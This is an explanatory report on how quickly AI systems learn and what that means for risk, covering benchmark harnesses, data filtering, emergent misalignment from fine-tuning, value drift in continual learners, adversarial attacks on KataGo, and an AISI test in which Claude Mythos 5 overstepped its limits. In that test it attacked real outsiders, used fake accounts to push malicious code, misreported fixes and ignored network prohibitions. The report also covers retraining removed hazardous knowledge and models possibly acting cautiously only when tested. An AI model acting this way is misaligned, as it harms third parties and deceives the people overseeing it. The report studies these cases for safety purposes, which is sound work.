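People see a picture on a screen, while a model may receive the same grid as thousands of numbers. If models couldn't read the grid, their low scores would be weak evidence about how well they learn. The foundation responds to this concern with an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. In a variant of one game, the model scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it search its past moves with code, so it could read that grid well enough. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, but only two of 14 people finished that game.

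People may also have an unfair advantage, as they did in Dubey and colleagues' video game, because they have spent their lives handling objects. ARC-AGI-3 removes familiar pictures such as keys and ladders but keeps objects, collisions and gravity. So the large gap between people and AI systems in March didn't prove that people have a better learning algorithm. For judging danger, though, it makes little difference whether a system fails at an unfamiliar task because it learns badly or because it lacks common sense.

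The difference between harnesses has led to the opposite complaint, that the high scores overstate the models' abilities. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two ran in different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not software designed for the benchmark.

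Results on the public games deserve more suspicion. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting it inside a larger agent system, but the 100% was on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. When a game went badly, they ran it again with another model and kept the better score, which the people in San Francisco couldn't do. The foundation ignores public scores in its official rankings. To show how little they mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human games.

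The result with the better harness is usually more relevant for assessing risk, since a criminal has no reason to choose the standard set-up. The standard result is better for comparing models. The large difference between the two results should worry anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities, because a test with a poor harness could miss most of what a model can do.

A harder problem is that companies may have trained their models on similar games. They had six months between the release of the benchmark and the release of Astra, with 25 public games to imitate. The private games were new to the models, but games of this general kind may not have been. In April the foundation wrote that models could reason well only in fields their training covered. The scores alone can't show whether that was already becoming untrue or companies had extended the training to cover games without instructions.

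Both explanations matter for risk. If Astra learned to explore unfamiliar systems in general, the ability should carry over to a strange computer network or obscure factory software. If it mainly practised on thousands of similar games, the result shows how quickly a company can remove the protection defenders get when a kind of task is unfamiliar to an AI system.

### Learning by changing the weights

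Test-time training updates a model's weights during the test, whereas the models discussed so far keep theirs fixed while they play. A system typically makes extra practice examples from the few in a puzzle, by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains on them before it answers. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, this helped the best system reach 53.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

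The winning team in 2025 also used test-time training, and its model of only 4 billion weights scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. But the team had first generated hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles for the model to train on, so the brief training on each test puzzle added to a great deal of earlier practice.

Two other systems had far less prior training. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, starts with an untrained network and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that a short rule that explains the examples will probably also give the missing answer. ARC Prize reports that it solved about 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

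Mithil Vakde built the other system to find out how little data current methods need. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

These results count against the idea that neural networks always need enormous amounts of data. But Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, and both systems did much worse when the rules had more steps. The systems can find a new combination of a few simple ideas. The results provide little evidence about whether a system could learn a subject in which each idea depends on the last, such as linear algebra.

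A system that could train itself might turn a handful of observations of an unforeseen situation into hundreds of practice examples. It would need access to its own weights, or to those of a model it had downloaded, and some way to tell whether an answer was right. Rotating a puzzle produces another valid puzzle, so extra examples made this way are reliable, but an attacker who has seen a security team respond twice can't produce reliable new examples by rearranging what happened. Safety tests of the original model may no longer apply once its weights have changed.

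Written instructions can supply some of the missing experience. A model might learn to operate an old control system from its manual, much as Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from a grammar book. This works only where a manual exists, and the knowledge may not last, as the test with Manchu and Kalamang showed. Better memory might help with that, as it did in the games.

### What the scores say about danger

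A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can explore unfamiliar software, infer how it works and use what it has found. This ability would help an attacker inside a network with unusual internal tools. But the games always respond the same way to the same action, and no opponent changes the rules after watching the player. A wrong move seldom does much harm. The median successful human attempt lasted about eight minutes, so the games don't require anyone to master a new field over months. The foundation says Astra isn't AGI, and Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027 about inventing new ideas.

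A low score is much weaker evidence of safety. It suggests that a system will struggle with the unfamiliar steps of a plan, at least in the harness used for the test, but it doesn't measure how well the system performs the familiar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

The same model scored 30.3% on ExploitGym, a computer-security test, according to the programmer Simon Willison, while Astra scored 42.4%. The model could hardly play the games, where its standard score was an eighth of Astra's, but it already had most of Astra's hacking skill.

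## Changes to a model after its main training: experiments, arguments and a survey

Developers can keep a model from learning dangerous skills by leaving text about them out of its training data. This protection lasts only until the model learns the missing material some other way, so it should work better on models that learn slowly.

### Putting missing knowledge back

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on weapons-related biology, using questions about fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered out about 8% of the documents, mostly by keyword. On the harder version of the test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, but their general knowledge was about as good as that of a model trained on unfiltered data.

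The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back in. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, or two passes through about 150 million tokens of specialist text. The experiment stopped there, so it gives only a minimum for how much training this kind of attack needs.

Biology students learn their subject from far less text than that. A model that learned as efficiently as a student might need only a few textbooks, so this safeguard depends partly on the model learning slowly. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider it very hard to overcome, even in today's models. The retraining took less than a day on two chips, and they think an attacker would mainly have trouble getting good enough text.

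The filtered models also did well on a test of 1,000 questions about the missing knowledge when the input included a passage with the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore get around the filter, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the passage has less need of the model. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented the models from using the supplied passages. But none of the safeguards they tried worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

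Later studies have extended the idea. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that extra computation helps filtered models less in the removed subject. *DETER* (2026) made the subject harder to relearn by combining filtering with training that suppresses it. However, the subject was ordinary medicine, and the largest model had only about a billion weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing information alone explains the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

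A skill seems harder to remove than a set of facts. TNW reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had left material on cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. This is probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

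Filtering also seems to do little to change how a model tends to behave. Two other research teams removed toxic text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but that a model can be abusive or obey a harmful request without such specific knowledge.

### How little it takes to change a model's conduct

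Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, for instance, and argued for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. (A model is misaligned when it acts on aims or tendencies that its developers didn't want it to have.)

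Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice. They wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained models on wrong answers. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money and began its list with robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when only part of the training data was bad: 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used only about 1,100 to 1,250 harmful examples in each field.

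If Betley's 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 3 million tokens, about 1% of the training that the filtered biology models resisted. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were very different, but it suggests that changing how a model behaves can take far less text than teaching it new knowledge.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining had already taught GPT-4o how villains behave, so fine-tuning only had to make it act like one. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity that was strongest when it processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The coin network learned quickly for a similar reason, because it was choosing among possibilities that its training had covered.

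Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a villainous persona. They tested models on 822 prompts and found that the misconduct faded as prompts became less similar to the fine-tuning examples, as measured inside the model before fine-tuning (average correlation −0.73). Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the effect by 52.5% on average. These results suggest the change is less sweeping than the most alarming answers make it look. But both accounts trace the change to what the model had learned before fine-tuning, which would explain why so few examples are enough to cause it.

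The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became consistently misaligned.

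Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and was still behaving normally. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. This helps a company that checks its model during training, but is less useful for an agent that learns continually from its work, unless someone keeps checking it.

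A model's overall rate of misalignment also doesn't show which kinds of misconduct it engages in. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, so the bad answers caused the change.

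*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that removing 20% of the bad examples from the training data could lower the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. The form of the data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training on web pages about villains and domination didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on the same pages did. A model can probably be trained on plenty of crime novels without harm, but training it to answer people as a criminal would is riskier.

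Good examples can also reverse misalignment quickly. Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to zero, and training it on correct health advice worked almost as well.

### How a system's aims could change in use

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, considers AI agents that keep learning after release. Unlike the models in these experiments, such agents would learn things that nobody had chosen in advance. The post argues that their goals and values could change through experience on the job, reflection, and contact with other copies of themselves.

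During ordinary training, a company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. An agent that learns at work instead learns whatever behaviour brings success there. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. In one experiment it mentions, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use.

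Experiments on current agents give this some support. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that helped, while its weights stayed fixed. Adding these notes to the agent's input lowered the share of requests for harmful code that it refused from 99.4% to 54.4%, and raised the share for which it produced working harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%. So an agent's behaviour can change even when its weights don't and its notes are only about fixing bugs.

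Shao and colleagues also gave leading models made-up records of past work, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. A customer-service agent, for example, might see that refunds please customers and start offering them to people who haven't asked. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action that had succeeded before in more than 60% of 40 such cases, against the interests of the customer or the company. The researchers wrote most of these records by hand, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

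Reflection could change an agent's values in a less obvious way. The LessWrong post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care above all about total welfare. The change might make them kinder to animals, but an extreme version could lead someone to favour killing everyone to end suffering.

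An agent might reflect on its values because two of its goals conflict, or because nobody has said what people would want in the situation it faces. Its developers might also encourage it to. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them. A discovery could also prompt reflection. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, and then argued that caring only about one's own future makes little sense. An AI system that changed its mind about what consciousness is might similarly change its mind about whose welfare counts.

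A chatbot without memory loses such conclusions when the chat ends, but an agent with lasting memory could save them and build on them. The claim is plausible, but the post supports it mainly with arguments and examples from philosophy. An agent that files invoices would have few reasons to question its values, while one that spent months running a research programme would have more.

Pursuing one goal can also affect whether an agent later takes up a new one. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents spent 15 steps trying to maximise profit and were then told to minimise emissions. GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched immediately, but results varied widely between model families.

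Copies of an agent could also pass values to one another. Companies have good reason to let copies share what they learn, through shared notes or weight updates. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because a copy that has them also has a reason to pass them on. Some chatbot personas have already spread in a similar way, by persuading users to post text online that makes other chatbots adopt the same persona.

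*Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with fixed weights and a separate memory, and found that a memory built up by one model also helped another. Bad lessons could presumably spread in the same way, and they may be hard to spot. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. That experiment changed the second model's weights, so it applies mainly to copies that train on each other's output, and less to copies that read each other's notes.

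### Readable notes and changed weights

The danger depends on where the learning is stored. If an agent keeps its lessons in a text file of limited length, people can read the file, search it for worrying conclusions and delete it to restore the agent that the company tested. If the lessons go into the weights, people can't simply read them, and after enough updates the agent may be very different from the one the company tested. The LessWrong post calls changes to the weights unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how far the agent can drift.

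Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, taught a language model seven tasks in a row and measured how much its internal response to general mathematics changed. In one version, training could change only a separate memory table, and the response had changed by 25% after the first task and 26% after the seventh. In two other versions, training changed the model through small sets of added weights. The response changed by 64% in one and 97% in the other, and the drift kept growing with each task. People can also inspect and undo changes to the memory table row by row.

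But a small internal change can still have a large effect on behaviour. The coding agent that began refusing fewer harmful requests had learned only through text. Undoing the change that caused the new behaviour may not restore the old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories and then restored the old description. The agent didn't go back to its original behaviour. The memories may have carried the change forward, although the evidence is tentative. To be safe, a company would have to delete everything the agent wrote after the change, including whatever made it useful.

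A disadvantage of text is that an agent whose personality and experience fit in a few files is easy to copy. The agent could use those files to set up a new agent without stealing any weights. Unreadable shared memory is still the greater danger, according to the LessWrong post.

Text may also not be enough for the hardest work. The post quotes Byrnes, who thinks language models would at least have to change their weights to invent one new field after another, if they could do it at all. According to the post, companies will probably be reluctant to give the public agents with unlimited, unreadable updates. They might keep such agents for their own research and release tested snapshots. Competition could change that, particularly if developers of open models released agents that learned better.

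Lasting learning would also weaken data filtering, because an agent could study the whole subject that was filtered out and keep what it learned. Someone could give it the material one piece at a time, which would be harder to notice than supplying an entire dataset at once.

### How later learning could help

The same abilities could make AI systems easier to correct. When an agent misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, its developer could immediately teach it to do better, without waiting for the next model. Retraining on 120 examples reversed emergent misalignment, which suggests that such corrections could be quick. But the misalignment was mild and the researchers had caused it themselves, and Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining won't fix every kind of misalignment.

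An agent that learns efficiently picks up both bad behavior and corrections faster. An agent that needs only three examples to learn a better way to handle complaints may also need only three to learn that lying to customers works. Whether efficiency makes the agent safer depends on whether its developers notice and correct bad lessons faster than it picks up new ones.

Readable memory would also let people monitor what an agent has learned over months, as well as what it is thinking now. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values better than what it tells people, because those choices would be harder to fake. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest.

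### What researchers expected

The people behind the LessWrong series also surveyed AI safety researchers. Ten replied, but one asked not to have their answers published. The other nine included Mallen, Nikola Jurkovic of METR, two doctoral students and four anonymous respondents. Every question was optional, so some results rest on only six or seven answers.

The table shows some of the results. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for support among all safety researchers, calculated as if the respondents had been a random sample. "Transformative" means able to do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

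| Opinion | Respondents who held it | Possible share of all researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread continual learners within three years are less than 50% likely | 5 of 7 | 29% to 96% |
| The first transformative AI systems will more likely than not be continual learners | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |
| Continual learners based on language models will reflect on their goals | 8 of 9 | 52% to nearly 100% |
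| Reflection will significantly change the goals of early transformative systems | 3 of 7 | 10% to 82% |

The respondents disagreed about most things. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest estimates were 70 percentage points apart. Only three of the 18 questions with numerical answers had every answer on the same side of the midpoint. But the respondents all expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to retrain models for harmful purposes, and thought research to clarify the subject would be valuable.

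The sample wasn't random either, because the organisers chose whom to ask. The respondents were commenting on a draft of the organisers' arguments, and one respondent, Mallen, had originated part of the case about values spreading between copies. A few responses are enough to establish that informed people disagree widely, but we can't tell from this survey which view is more common. The most interesting result may be that most respondents expected agents to reflect on their goals, but fewer than half expected this to change those goals much. That is a reason to treat reflection and a change of goals as separate predictions.

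Staff at Anthropic had been more confident about timing. In the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. That December, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others expected it to take longer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought in October 2025 that fixing the shortcomings of AI agents, including their inability to learn continually, would take about a decade. Patel's middle estimate for when AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person had been 2032.

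Agents got better at learning from notes in 2026. In *Learning on the Job*, published in July, an agent with a growing memory succeeded 2.6 times as often on a single attempt as one that could only look things up in a fixed collection. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. This fits Mowshowitz's February forecast that stored skills and information in the input would mostly solve the problem.

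But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) concludes that current agents still can't reliably improve from experience over long periods of use. If that is right, Douglas's prediction has not come true, except on a loose reading. Such agents fall well short of the standard set by Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting older knowledge.

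Outsiders might not know if a company had got further. One survey respondent suspected that agents inside AI companies may already share much of what they learn, through common code and instruction files.

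## What data-hungry systems have already done

Every leading AI system so far has needed far more data than a person, so slow learners can do anything these systems have done. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular harm is possible. Even many such cases cannot prove that slow learning sets no upper limit on harm, because a system might do many alarming things and still fail at a step that a catastrophe requires.

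### New mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

Smaller announcements had come first. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had disproved a central conjecture about a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: if you place a given number of points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In August the company released ten more results, from an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. Training the model had already cost vastly more. Each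 problem had been open for at least a decade, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. One result was the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite algebraic structure that finite ones can't closely approximate. Mathematicians hadn't known whether any existed.

Byrnes had doubted that language models could come up with useful new concepts. OpenAI later released a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on the same day it posted the 722 manuscripts. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

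In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that the paper is only five pages long.

Byrnes could fairly reply that a new construction is much less than a new field in which each concept depends on the last. But it is hard to defend the broader claim that systems trained on huge amounts of data can only repeat what people have already thought of.

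### How a checker supplies practice

Mathematics is an unusually good subject for a slow learner because a computer can check the answers. A program can confirm that each step of a proof written in the language Lean follows from the ones before. Checking a proof that isn't in this form is slow. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. About 45% of the October papers came with checkable code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day because of a sign error.

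Models can increasingly translate proofs into Lean themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours.

A checker also lets a system produce its own training data, because reinforcement learning can reward the attempted proofs that pass. The model gradually learns to prove harder statements without anyone having to write examples.

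This works only if the checker is very reliable. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the attempts are correct, and that the checker passes every correct attempt but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{share of passed attempts that are correct} = \frac{p}{p + f(1 - p)}$$

On a hard problem, perhaps one attempt in a thousand is correct. If the checker wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, only about 9% of the attempts it passes are correct, so the model trains mostly on mistakes. With a checker that never passes a bad attempt, the model trains only on correct ones, however rare they are.

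*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that made some of its own practice problems. AlphaProof first trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated a huge number of variants of that problem, such as special cases and related statements, and trained on those before returning to the original.

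AlphaProof, which uses a form of test-time training, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. It took up to three days to solve a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

AlphaProof still needed many examples to learn, but people no longer had to find them. A single problem, normally far too little data to learn from, could yield as many examples as the system could use.

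The same approach should work wherever attempts can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably, as when someone looks for flaws in a private copy of some software. It suits laboratory work and political persuasion much less, because nobody can test millions of attempts and get a reliable result for each.

### The Go program that fell for a trick

Training a system on practice it generates itself can also leave surprising gaps in its skill. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

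The attacking program began with random play and trained against fixed versions of KataGo, early and weak ones at first, then stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's moves, but had no access to the weights. It first found a way to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Learning to do this took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

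The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained the attacker again. This time the attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and leave it undefended when the whole ring was about to be captured.

KataGo normally looks ahead before it moves, and the more positions it examines, the better it plays. The table shows how often the attacks won.

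| Attack | Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing | Strongest version in 2022 | None | 99.9% |
| Ring | The same, with the rule on passing | None | 100% |
| Ring | The same, with the rule on passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring | Strongest version in 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| New ring attack | Retrained version from May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

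When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the programs that attack it are so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs beat them. People can also learn the ring trick and use it without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

The last row of the table shows how hard the weakness is to repair. KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training games, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still beat it with a bigger, more oblong ring. The extra training did make the attack harder and may have reduced the number of tricks that work.

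With its weights fixed and no looking ahead, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the same attacker. A professional would presumably become suspicious after one or two losses. This result is probably the best observed case for the view that skill without fast learning is fragile. It also supports Chollet's claim that practice can't cover everything, even in a game with simple rules and unlimited practice.

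The KataGo result is less reassuring as a guide to defending against dangerous AI. The attack required a copy of KataGo to practise on and a great many games. Defenders might have both if a dangerous system were built on a model anyone can download, but they might not get a second attempt against one that was hidden or stolen. AI systems also do defensive work, such as looking for malicious code, and those that no longer learn after training would have the same kind of weakness as attacking systems with that limit. An attacker who could test tricks on a private copy of a defensive system might find one that works every time.

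### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the 122 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

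Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten cases to Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, which the maintainer never did. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and found no real-world harm.

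AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, so Mythos 5 didn't have to break out of anything. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some challenges also had faulty instructions, which prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to use that network anyway.

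Still, Mythos 5 did all this with fixed weights. In the worst case, it tried permitted methods first and looked for another way in when they failed. After an outside developer warned that its code was malicious, it made excuses, pretended to fix the problem and tried to put the code back. It kept going until it used up its token budget. Its training had thoroughly covered writing code and persuasive messages, and it could adapt to a setback by combining these skills differently. It failed to get past people who looked closely at what it had submitted, although one failure doesn't show that it would usually fail at this.

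Poor understanding may have made the model more dangerous here. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulations at AISI that recreated the situation. In them, Mythos 5 often argued, invalidly, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. A system quicker to work out its circumstances might have realised that the project was real.

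But understanding alone might not have been enough. In the simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

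Newer Claude models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models were behaving cautiously because they realised someone was testing them. If so, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

There had been other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further cases as serious as these four. (The search didn't include AISI's test.)

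These incidents show that a data-hungry system can attack outsiders without anyone asking it to. We can't tell from them how often this would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few tasks involve hacking.

### Paid work

Gradual disempowerment depends less on attacks than on AI being able to do people's jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested this ability by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation. It counted how often the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

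In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top success rate rose sixteenfold over that period, while leading models still needed far more training data than a person does.

So slow learning hasn't kept AI out of skilled work. But a freelance project usually comes with a written brief and ends when the client gets the files, so it suits a system that starts each job afresh. The index provides much less evidence about the jobs Patel expects to resist automation, in which a person improves over months by learning how a particular firm works. A client would also have to check which 41% of the results are good enough, which cancels some of the value of using the system.

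### The limits that METR found

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

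METR had described some of the limits in June, when it evaluated Mythos 5 before its release. METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had, but occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. The tasks weren't hard enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

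These limits are consistent with slow learning. People keep learning about a project as they work on it for several weeks, and good research judgement is hard to teach with an automated checker because nobody knows for months whether a choice was right. Models do much better on software tasks where a computer can easily check progress. In its June progress report, METR says that current agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks. But misreading an instruction isn't obviously a failure to learn, and METR based its conclusion on what the models could do, whatever the cause of their limits.

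METR used similar reasoning in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The lack of reports is useful evidence because many people were using the model, and some would probably have noticed if it had. It is much weaker evidence about a model that only its developer can use, or about a harm that only has to happen once.

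By November, METR was less sure how much safety margin remained. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, METR (2026) had judged the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

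## Safety rules that assume a fixed model and a costly training run

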